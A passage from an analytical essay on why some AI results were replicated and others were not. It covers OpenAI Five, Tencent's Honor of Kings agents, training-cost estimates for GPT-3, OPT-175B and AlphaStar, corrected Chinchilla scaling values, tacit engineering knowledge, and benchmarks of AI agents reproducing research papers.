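OpenAI performed more than 20 of these operations. It estimates that retraining from scratch after each one would have taken 40 months, although it would have made fewer changes if each had required retraining. The surgery tools could not easily remove anything from the network, so unneeded parts stayed in it. One team member discovered that, for reasons nobody understood, setting 128 of these leftover values to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version.

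### The record against people

In August 2018 the agent lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. From October it won all 12 games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams, the last two against OG in April 2019. OpenAI attributes the improvement since the championship to eight times as much training compute. By the OG match, the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

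In the public games that followed, 29 of 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five, which lost 42 games in total. It won 99.0% of the 4,117 games that people did not abandon. Because anyone could enter, these games show that ordinary players rarely found a weakness in four days, but they are weaker evidence of its level against professionals.

### Rerun, OpenAI's own retraining

OpenAI then tested whether it could get the same result without the ten months of changes. Between May and July 2019 it trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final code and game version. This took 150 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five had used 770 by the time of the OG match, about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

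This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on luck or on the particular history of one training run. Rerun is not a replication in the sense used here, because the same team used its own code and machines. Berner and colleagues also report no matches between Rerun and professionals. An agent can beat one opponent reliably and still be weaker against others, as AlphaStar's training showed. That is less likely here, because in OpenAI's tests against a pool of reference agents, Rerun also scored slightly higher than the version that beat OG. But most of that pool came from OpenAI Five's own training, so the opponents were not very varied.

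An outsider would have needed more than the 150 petaflop/s-days. That figure covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of training OpenAI Five. It also leaves out the earlier work that made Rerun possible. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have started with such a run, because the final code and settings came from what they had learned along the way.

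However, a copy might have needed fewer machines. Rerun trained for two months on 1,024 GPUs and 51,200 CPUs. Berner and colleagues estimate that with batches an eighth of the size, training would have taken five months, and probably longer, since large batches seem to help more as the agent improves. Their experiments with such batches used 128 GPUs and 6,400 CPUs, which is slightly fewer GPUs and about half the CPUs that Tencent used for its StarCraft agent TStarBot-X. If the estimate is even roughly right, a company willing to wait could have afforded the training run.

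Even OpenAI ran into an unexpected problem when it trained a new agent to repeat its work on OpenAI Five. The problem involved Divine Rapier, a powerful item that enemies can pick up if its owner dies. The original agent got access to the item late in training and learned to use it without trouble. The new agent had access from the start and got worse as it began to use the item. It kept improving only when OpenAI banned the item. OpenAI suspects that the original agent coped because its heroes already shared all their rewards when the item was introduced. Anyone rebuilding OpenAI Five can now read about this problem, but OpenAI may have avoided others by accident without noticing them.

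### What OpenAI published

Berner and colleagues published their paper in December 2019, eight months after the OG match. It is unusually detailed, listing every input to the network, the reward for each event, the main training settings, the rule for choosing opponents and the major surgeries. OpenAI also released recordings of the games.

OpenAI did not release the trained weights or the complete training system. *Revolutionizing Esports With AI Achievements in Dota 2*, an article on the esports site bo3.gg, describes the full training pipeline as proprietary. OpenAI retired the agent from competition after the OG match and switched it off after the public games. Anyone who built a copy could therefore compare it with recordings of OpenAI Five but could not have it play against OpenAI Five.

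Anyone replicating OpenAI Five would also have to rebuild its connection to the game. OpenAI first read the game's state through Dota 2's scripting interface for bots. This was rather slow, so OpenAI replaced it with a faster method, added with Valve's cooperation.

### Tencent's agents for Honor of Kings

The system most similar to OpenAI Five plays Honor of Kings, a mobile game that Tencent publishes. Like Dota 2, it is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), normally played by two teams of five. Tencent first built an agent for one-on-one matches. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system with 600,000 CPU cores and 1,064 GPUs that generated about 500 years' worth of play per hero every day.

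The five-a-side agent followed in 2020. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that it could play 40 heroes with no restrictions on items. Tencent used much of OpenAI's design, including a recurrent layer, one set of weights for all five heroes and a variant of PPO. The network had only 17 million weights, and training took two weeks on 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs.

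Tencent's main change was the order in which the agent met the heroes. OpenAI had picked heroes at random for every training game. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million ways to form two teams, but with 40 there are 214 billion, so an agent that meets them at random gets little practice with any one combination. Tencent trained in three stages:

1. It divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network on each, always with the same two teams.
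2. It trained a single larger network to imitate all four.
3. It continued training this network with random teams.

Tencent also tried picking heroes at random from the start. With 20 heroes this worked but took 192 hours, compared with 144 for the staged method. With 40 heroes, the staged method reached the target rating in 336 hours, while the randomly trained agent was still 400 points below it after 480 hours, a gap at which it would win about one game in eleven. These results fit OpenAI's trouble with 25 heroes and cast doubt on its estimate for 80, although Tencent tested OpenAI's approach in its own game and with a much smaller network.

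The agent played professional teams every week from February to April 2020 and won 40 of 42 matches. In May, Tencent put it into the public game for five days, open only to players at about the highest rank. It won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. People could play it repeatedly and earned rewards for beating it, so this was a much harder test than OpenAI Five's public games.

Tencent therefore had an agent that beat professionals at a similar game within about a year of OpenAI's win. This is an emulation, since Tencent changed both the game and the training method. Nobody can say which agent was stronger, because they never played the same game. Neither agent covered all of its game. Honor of Kings had 101 heroes in October 2020, and *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* gives the number as 113.

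Outsiders gained little from the emulation. With the paper, Tencent published recordings of matches and promised to develop smaller tasks based on the game for other researchers, but it did not announce a release of the trained agent. The company continued to use the technology to test whether heroes were evenly matched and to take over for players who lost their connection.

### Small substitutes

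Individuals and small groups have built tools and simplified games instead. bo3.gg mentions community projects for Dota 2 and open-source wrappers, which let an outside program control the game's bots. Anyone using a wrapper still has to write the training system and run an enormous number of games. None of these projects is known to have produced an agent near professional level.

PufferLib, a free library for reinforcement learning, instead replaces the game with a miniature version of Dota 2. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes this version, which has five heroes with three abilities each and keeps the towers, the computer-controlled soldiers and the two teams of five. It runs at over a million steps a second on one processor core. OpenAI got fewer than four steps a second from each copy of the real game, which it ran at about half normal speed to fit more games on its machines. The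 steps are not equivalent, because the real game has far more to calculate, but the difference explains why a single desktop GPU can train PufferLib's agents.

The code and trained agents are public. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes a cluster of eight desktop machines that cost about $35,000 in total. The library's standard networks have at most about a million weights, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five. Suarez's largest experiment, in a different game, covered roughly 12,000 years of play in just over three days on six GPUs. A small group can now generate a large amount of simulated experience if the game runs fast enough. But PufferLib reproduces only part of OpenAI Five's method and does not reproduce its performance, because an agent trained on the miniature game cannot play Dota 2.

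| System | Game | Heroes | Training | Best reported result | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | 17 of 117 | Up to 1,536 GPUs for updates alone, 10 months | 2–0 against the world champions | No |
| Rerun (2019) | Dota 2 | 17 of 117 | 1,024 GPUs, 2 months | Over 98% of games against OpenAI Five | No |
| Tencent's agent (2020) | Honor of Kings | 40 of 101 | 320 GPUs, 2 weeks | 40 of 42 matches against professional teams | None announced in the paper |
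| PufferLib's MOBA agent (2025) | Miniature Dota 2 | 5 | One GPU | None against professionals | Yes |

As of December 2026, no open agent is known to match OpenAI Five at Dota 2 with 17 heroes. None is known to play the full game at a professional level either, though a replication would not require that, since OpenAI Five never played the full game.

The nearest recent work is on Warcraft III, the strategy game in which Dota began as a fan-made map. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that a developer known as ToraxXx trained an agent that wins 90% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent. That opponent cheats by seeing the whole map and receiving double income. During training, ToraxXx kept adjusting the opponent's income so that the agent won about half the time and always had something to learn.

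Beating a built-in opponent is much easier than beating professionals. OpenAI's hand-written Dota 2 bot, which could defeat beginners but not experienced amateurs, scored about 105 on OpenAI's rating scale. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254, and a lead of about 8 points on that scale is enough to win 80% of games.

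## Whether the cost of scale explains the delays

At 2022 prices, one successful training run of GPT-3, AlphaStar or OpenAI Five would have cost a few million dollars. Universities and volunteers could not pay that much on their own, but many companies could. Cost helps explain who copied GPT-3 and when. It does not explain why GPT-3 is the only one of the three that an open system has fully matched, because the other two would have cost about as much to copy.

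### How to estimate the cost of a run

Cottier's survey for Rethink Priorities includes a simple model of what a language-model project spends on computing:

cost = K × Q × P × D / U

- Q is the number of operations in the final training run.
- P is the list price of one operation on a rented chip working at top speed.
- D is the share of the list price that the developer really pays. Cottier assumed 63% for a company that rents for a year and 30% for one that owns its machines.
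- U is utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves.
- K is a multiplier for everything besides the final run, such as trial runs, failed runs and testing.

In 2022 Google rented out NVIDIA's A100 chips for about $0.0026 per 10^15 operations, or $2.90 an hour. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would therefore have cost about $0.8 million at list price if the chips had always run at top speed and the first attempt had worked. Cottier described three teams that might try it under more realistic conditions, and the formula gives these costs:

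| Team | U | D | K | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory with its own machines | 50% | 30% | 2 | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with four experienced engineers | 40% | 35% | 4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them, renting | 30% | 63% | 5 | $8.6 million |

In Cottier's cost model, the least experienced team would pay almost nine times as much as the leading laboratory for the same final AI model. Cottier was 70% confident that the cost model is right to within a factor of two.

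The assumptions about utilisation are realistic. When Meta trained OPT-175B, each chip reached up to 147 trillion operations a second, or 47% of its top speed. EleutherAI reached 38% with GPT-NeoX-20B.

The multiplier is harder to estimate. Cottier used 3, with a range of 2 to 5. One researcher at an industrial laboratory said that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much computing for preliminary work as for the final run. For GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's preliminary work needed only half as much computing as the final run, but EleutherAI had already trained several smaller models, and a leading member thought the team had been lucky. Zhang and colleagues estimated that trial runs, comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the total for OPT-175B. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lowered the range to between 1.2 and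 4, with a median of 2.2. BigScience, for example, spent about 63% of its computing on models smaller than the full BLOOM.

### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

Cottier's 2022 estimates, with 90% ranges, show how much cheaper the copy was than the original:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing for the project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

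The estimate for OPT-175B's final run agrees fairly well with Meta's logbook, which records 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Those hours add up to 33 days, but the run took two months because of failures and restarts. Renting the machines for the whole period would have cost nearly twice as much.

Newer chips account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second. The A100 can do 312 trillion, and by 2022 it cost about as much to rent. Cottier thinks the A100 could be up to six times as efficient in practice. It also has more memory, so fewer chips can hold the same model. Zhang and colleagues put OPT-175B's carbon emissions at 75 tons, about a seventh of the estimated 500 tons for GPT-3, although emissions also depend on the source of the electricity.

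A company that waited two years could therefore do the same calculation for a fraction of the price.

In the later study, Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at about $4 million, a twelfth of the earlier estimate. They counted only the value that chips lose while a developer uses them, about 28% a year, rather than the price of renting them. This explains only part of the difference, because using rental prices about doubled their results on average. For OPT-175B's final run, their method gives $0.7 million, about a third of the estimate based on the logbook. The lower figures may suit a company that already owns the machines and will use them again, but they are too low for a newcomer.

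A newcomer has to rent the machines or buy them. By the study's formula, buying Meta's 992 A100s would have cost about $30 million at the 2020 price, including servers and networking. None of these figures includes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models they examined, which included GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

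### What it would cost to repeat AlphaStar

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates the cost of AlphaStar at $3,244,032. It multiplies the 12 agents in the league by 32 TPUs each, 1,056 hours (44 days) and Google's price of $8 an hour.

The exact figure is misleading because, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, it excludes evaluation and tuning (the trial runs needed to find good settings). It also covers only the TPUs, not the ordinary processors that ran 192,000 games of StarCraft II at once. If tuning and failed runs tripled the cost, as Cottier assumed for language models, the TPUs alone would come to almost $10 million.

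A company could spend less by replicating only part of a result. The teams that rebuilt AlphaStar for a single StarCraft II race used far less hardware, but they had to change the method to make it work.

### How much a better recipe would have saved

A copier could also have saved money by following DeepMind's Chinchilla findings and training a smaller model on more text. A formula from the same research gives an estimate of the saving. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss, L, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token:

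L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training. DeepMind published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. Limited training data added about four times as much loss as limited size, so the model was too large for the data it was trained on. Cottier used the six-operations rule (6 × N × D) to find the model that would reach the same loss with the least compute. It has about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00. Training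 it would take 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of what GPT-3 used.

That saving is too large, because the published values were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 of DeepMind's runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly with the published values. DeepMind had rounded the values too much for publication, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best ones. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

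Repeating Cottier's calculation with each set of values gives these results:

| Values | GPT-3's predicted loss | Cheapest model with the same loss | Operations | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 2.00 | 15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 1.98 | 20 billion parameters, 1.06 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
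| Corrected | 2.01 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |

The corrected model has about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The version based on the published values has 78.

The correction affects who could have afforded a copy. Cottier estimated that the cheaper model would cost $0.29 million to train on a developer's own machines, or $0.96 million on rented ones. The corrected values raise these estimates to about $0.5 million and $1.8 million.

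EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B with about a third of GPT-3's compute, according to the survey's own figure of 9.3 × 10^22 operations. Cottier's text mistakenly says three times. By the published formula, EleutherAI already had almost enough computing power to match GPT-3, but by the corrected formula it had only half of what it needed.

Even the corrected saving is uncertain, because the formula has to be extrapolated far beyond the data. DeepMind's experiments with fixed compute budgets went up to 3 × 10^21 operations, about a hundredth of GPT-3's total. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested this kind of extrapolation on four sets of real training results. They found formulas that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard method chose. When they extended these formulas to 300 times the largest run, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed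 by a factor of between 14 and 146. Those are the most extreme cases, and GPT-3 requires a shorter extrapolation, but the estimated saving of 1.6 times could easily be far off.

The general advice to train smaller models on more text is better supported. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same compute, but it scored 67.5% on the MMLU exams to Gopher's 60.0%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's guidance still held when the analysis was changed in various ways.

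Meta's LLaMA suggests that copiers could eventually save more than the corrected formula implies. The formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for the 13-billion-parameter version, slightly worse than the 2.01 it predicts for GPT-3, yet that version usually beat GPT-3 in Meta's tests. The formula describes models with DeepMind's design and training text, so improvements in either could explain the difference. Loss is also only a rough guide to test scores.

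None of this could have shortened the wait for OPT-175B, because DeepMind published its findings two months after Meta's training run had ended.

### Similar costs, different outcomes

If cost decided which results were copied, OpenAI Five should have been easier to copy than GPT-3. Even by OpenAI's first, slightly higher figure of 800 petaflop/s-days, OpenAI Five used less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and Rerun used about 4%. Berner and colleagues wrote that AlphaStar and another project of the time had "matched or slightly exceeded our scale", which suggests that AlphaStar was not much larger than OpenAI Five.

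Operation counts understate the cost of training game agents, because OpenAI's totals cover only the GPUs that updated the network. Those GPUs also ran slowly. Rerun used about 512 of them, and each averaged about 5 trillion operations a second over its two months of training, a thirtieth of the speed that Meta's newer chips reached with OPT-175B.

A rough estimate in dollars is fairer. At $2.90 an hour, these 512 GPUs would have cost about $2.2 million for two months. If they accounted for about 30% of the total cost, as GPUs did in OpenAI Five's training, the whole run would have cost about $7 million. Much of this paid for speed, since the five-month version with an eighth of the machines would have cost a little over $2 million.

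| System | Training compute | Approximate cost of one successful run | Open match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | $12 million for the original, $2 million for OPT-175B | Yes |
| AlphaStar | Probably close to OpenAI Five's | $3.2 million for the TPUs alone | In part, for single races |
| OpenAI Five | 770–800 petaflop/s-days, or 150 for Rerun | $2–7 million for a run like Rerun | None known |

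The estimates for the game agents could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and they apply only to a copier that already has working code and good settings. Even so, the costs overlap too much to explain the different outcomes. Tencent, for example, could clearly have afforded to copy OpenAI Five, but it used its computing power for StarCraft II and its own game, Honor of Kings.

### Who could afford to copy, and when

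Cost explains who built models like GPT-3 much better than it explains the delays. Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the largest obstacle to the spread of such models, and the resources of the organisations that built them are consistent with this. EleutherAI spent almost nothing of its own on GPT-NeoX-20B because the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the machines. French research agencies gave BigScience computing time worth about $3.4 million. AI21 Labs had raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, so a model that cost several million dollars was a large bet. For Naver, with about $13 billion in assets, a similar model was a small expense.

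Cottier guessed that thousands of companies, and most states, had enough money to pay for the computing needed to build a model like GPT-3. Only about ten organisations built one in the two years after GPT-3. Money was necessary, but most of those that had enough did not try. Even Google, which had the means from the start, was slow to commit.

The same computing has probably become much cheaper since then. Cottier and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year. If this trend held from mid-2022 to December 2026, prices fell by a factor of about four. OPT-175B's final run would now cost about $450,000, or between $300,000 and $700,000 given the uncertainty in the trend. AlphaStar's TPU time would cost about $750,000. These are projections, not quoted prices, and strong demand for AI chips could have kept rents higher. A model that matched GPT-3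 using the corrected Chinchilla recipe might cost less than $300,000.

If cost had been the main obstacle to replication, open copies of all three systems should have appeared as computing became cheaper. This happened with GPT-3. Within a year of OPT-175B's release, the public could download a model that surpassed GPT-3. Training an agent like OpenAI Five has also become cheaper, but nobody is known to have released one more than seven years after its win over OG.

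## Engineering knowledge that papers leave out

A company with enough money to copy GPT-3 or OpenAI Five might still have lacked the necessary tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not fully put into words and perhaps cannot. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a list of instructions. If building large AI systems depends on such knowledge, a detailed paper and a large budget are not enough to copy one.

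### Lasers and atomic bombs

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it.

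Collins later described a common cause of failure in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold its heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, but someone with only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long. The long lead resisted sudden changes in current enough to stop the laser from working.

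Personal contact could also show builders what they could ignore. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory tried to machine them that precisely and found it impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

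Scientists who saw each other as competitors deliberately withheld some details, so not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. One told Collins that visitors got "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases, the people with working lasers did not know why the lasers worked, so they could not have explained it.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took five years, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked on the American project. Those scientists could list the bomb's parts, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve.

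MacKenzie acknowledges a serious weakness in this evidence. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Some counterevidence comes from a secret American project, described in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, which asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. But they only had to produce a credible design, and most of the problems in the Soviet and British programmes arose in turning a design into a working bomb.

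If AI is like these cases, attempts to copy a system from papers alone should fail or take a long time, and former members of the original team should be able to copy it quickly. Copying should also become faster once someone has written the know-how into software.

### Copies made from papers

Some AI copies did run into this kind of trouble. Tencent's faithful copy of AlphaStar's league failed, and both Meta and BigScience struggled with unstable training and made choices that may have weakened their models. But those models, OPT-175B and BLOOM, still came fairly close to GPT-3. A language model with a slightly wrong setting is usually only slightly worse, whereas a TEA laser with one lead too long did not work at all. A commenter on Cottier's survey added that GPT-3 had a simple design with few settings, none of them very sensitive, and that the hard part was spreading the model over many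 processors.

The published cases may give too favourable a picture, since a team that fails has little reason to announce it. Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers avoids this problem because he counted the failures. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Raff reproduced 162 of them, or 64%, without using the original code. The text was therefore enough for an experienced researcher in most cases, a much better record than Collins found for lasers. The 64% is still only a rough measure of tacit knowledge, because some of the other 93 results may have been wrong. An experiment that one researcher can repeat is also far smaller than GPT-3's training.

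Much of what these papers leave out is ordinary information that their authors could have included. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI systems based on 20 papers from a leading conference, each of which needed added clarifications from its original authors. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing 100 newer papers required, and could take the figure directly from only 20. For seven papers, they found that a file the authors had released gave a different setting from the one in the paper, so someone who followed the paper exactly would be running a different experiment.

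Details like these are not tacit in MacKenzie's sense, because the authors can supply them when asked. But if the authors don't answer, the missing details slow replication just as much as tacit knowledge would. The OPT-175B team had one advantage over most groups that tried to copy lasers, because the GPT-3 paper listed its main settings.

### Copies made by former staff

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether know-how moves with people. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper. In another comment on Cottier's survey, a reader guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after it started, but offered no evidence for the date.

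Even if the guess is right, it doesn't show that former staff work faster. Anthropic would have had its model about ten months before Meta published OPT-175B, but Meta's project took 78 days, less than half of Anthropic's supposed six months. Meta already had the machines and the engineers, while Anthropic had to set up a company. The most likely reason Anthropic finished first is that it started earlier. Its founders already believed in large language models, and Meta took longer to decide to build one.

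DeepMind's quick success with Gopher is just as hard to interpret. Geoffrey Irving may have brought useful technical knowledge from OpenAI, but Irving's account covers when the work started, not how the team solved its problems.

Rerun, the agent that OpenAI retrained with a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute, is better evidence that experience saves effort. The saving is a rough measure of what OpenAI had learned in ten months, although by then much of that knowledge was in the code and not only in people's heads. Even so, the team did not realize that the late introduction of an item, Divine Rapier, would matter, much as the laser builders had overlooked the length of an electrical lead.

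When a team is small, a few people who change jobs can take much of the relevant experience with them. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people and OPT-175B a core team of 11. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, and the British scientists had not worked on every part of the bomb. Britain's slow progress on its own atomic bomb is therefore weak evidence that hiring a few veterans of an AI project would achieve little.

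### Training know-how as shared code

The GPT-3 paper did not explain how OpenAI had spread the model across its processors, and OpenAI did not release the software that did it. This was a substantial gap because the model was far too large to train on one processor. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weight, its gradient and several other numbers, or about 2,800 gigabytes for 175 billion parameters. The V100 processors of the time held at most 32 gigabytes each, so a single copy of the model needed at least 88 of them, not counting the memory used to process text.

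Developers divide the work in several ways, which they usually combine:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside each layer of the network among several processors. These have to exchange results constantly, so they normally sit in the same server.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of processors a different set of layers, and the text passes from one group to the next as on an assembly line.
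- **Data parallelism** runs several copies of the whole model on different text and averages their gradients.

A poor combination wastes a lot of money. In a simple pipeline with p stages, where each batch of text is cut into m pieces, every stage sits idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time while it waits for the first piece to arrive or the last to finish. With eight stages and eight pieces, the processors are idle 47% of the time. Using 64 pieces cuts this to 10%, but the pieces may then be too small to keep each processor fully busy. Engineers who have never trained such a model must use trial and error to find the rough starting point that experienced engineers already know.

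NVIDIA put much of this knowledge into Megatron-LM, a free library for training large language models. It released the first version in September 2019, with a model based on GPT-2. In April 2021 a team led by Deepak Narayanan explained how to combine all three methods on thousands of processors, and published the code. Microsoft's free library DeepSpeed also saves memory, by dividing some of the numbers that training needs among the copies of the model so no copy has to store them all.

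Cottier found that AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM, and that all of them also used DeepSpeed, except apparently Meta. Sid Black, who did much of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that both libraries were frustrating and slow to adapt, but that he was glad to have them. Google, DeepMind and Huawei used other software.

Toby Shevlane, who studied how AI laboratories release their research, reported in 2022 that Megatron-LM had made models like GPT-2 very easy to train for anyone with enough processors. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 told him that with this code and enough money, "a high school student could do it". Cottier thinks the same is largely true of GPT-3. That is harder to accept, because Meta's engineers used Megatron-LM and still had to intervene repeatedly to keep OPT-175B's training going. The library gave them a way to divide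 a model among processors, but no method for dealing with sudden rises in the error. Meta's published logbook has since given other developers a record of how one team tried to handle such problems.

The timing fits the idea that shared code speeds up copying. AI21 Labs announced its model four months after the 2021 version of Megatron-LM came out, and the open models of GPT-3's size followed in 2022. But NVIDIA's much faster A100 processors came into wide use during the same period, and interest in large models was growing, so it is impossible to say how much of the progress came from the software.

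For game agents, shared code has made less difference. DI-star's public training code gave outsiders much of what DeepMind had withheld, but no one is known to have used it to reproduce AlphaStar in full. MacKenzie describes a similar case in Iraq's nuclear programme, which bought specialised furnaces, presses and relevant computer programs but had no bomb by 1991. However, an Israeli air raid had disabled the programme's reactor, so a lack of skill was only one of its problems.

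### Whether computing power can replace know-how

A sceptic could still doubt that tacit knowledge is a separate obstacle. Engineers at OpenAI learned how to train GPT-3 by running experiments, and anyone with enough processors can run them too. Rediscovery was possible even in the classic cases. Collins notes that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced TEA laser, and the Soviet Union, France and China all built atomic bombs with little personal help from people who had already built one.

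Cottier ranks the shortage of expertise as the second-largest obstacle to copying GPT-3, after the difficulty of getting enough computing power. But in Cottier's cost model, an inexperienced team can still copy GPT-3 if it pays for more computing. If so, the two obstacles are largely the same. It is similarly unclear whether bomb design and plutonium production were separate obstacles for the nuclear programmes.

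The sceptic is right about anything that a small experiment can reveal. A team can compare dozens of settings on a billion-parameter model for a tiny fraction of the cost of GPT-3. But some problems, such as the instability that Meta and BigScience met, appear only in very large models, where each experiment costs a large fraction of what a full training run does. An experienced colleague would have helped the two teams most with these problems, because experimenting was so expensive.

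Tacit knowledge therefore mattered most to teams that could barely pay for one full run, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. For a rich company, lacking it more likely meant delay and extra expense. Tencent built its Honor of Kings agent without OpenAI's code and could very probably have learned to copy OpenAI Five as well, so a lack of know-how is a poor explanation for why nobody copied it.

### How well AI agents reproduce papers

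Others could replicate a result sooner if AI agents could work out the know-how that papers leave out. Agents built from language models can now write code, run it and respond to the results, and researchers have tested how well they reproduce published work.

In PaperBench, released in April 2025, an agent received a paper and its authors' clarifications and had to write all the code from scratch. Starace and colleagues divided the 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, such as running a particular experiment or matching a particular result, and weighted them by importance. The best agent in the main test, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

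People did better, but not by a wide margin. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it hardly improved after the first hour. Even with the authors' clarifications, an expert could not come close to fully reproducing a typical paper in two days.

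These models are now well out of date. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four newer ones in September 2026 on 100 papers from a 2025 conference. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce one central result within a set margin.

| What the papers' authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

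The last row is the closest to copying a system from its paper. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the processor time available to them, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the low score. This also counts against the view that computing power alone is enough. The agents' most common mistake was to write a version of the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against a published figure before committing many resources to it.

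The best models would probably score higher. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and report that recent models have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, an older test in which the agent only has to rerun the authors' code. Nobody tried to reproduce the 100 papers by hand, so some of the failures may be due to the papers rather than the agent. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number.

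Better working habits seem to help. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a procedure that requires an agent to record its evidence for each result and pass a set of checks before declaring the work finished. All twelve test runs passed the checks, but this doesn't necessarily mean that every number matched. Outside machine learning, *PRBench* (2026) gave agents 30 physics papers to reproduce. The best agent scored 34% overall, and none reproduced any paper's results completely. The agents understood the methods fairly well but often failed to get the right numbers.

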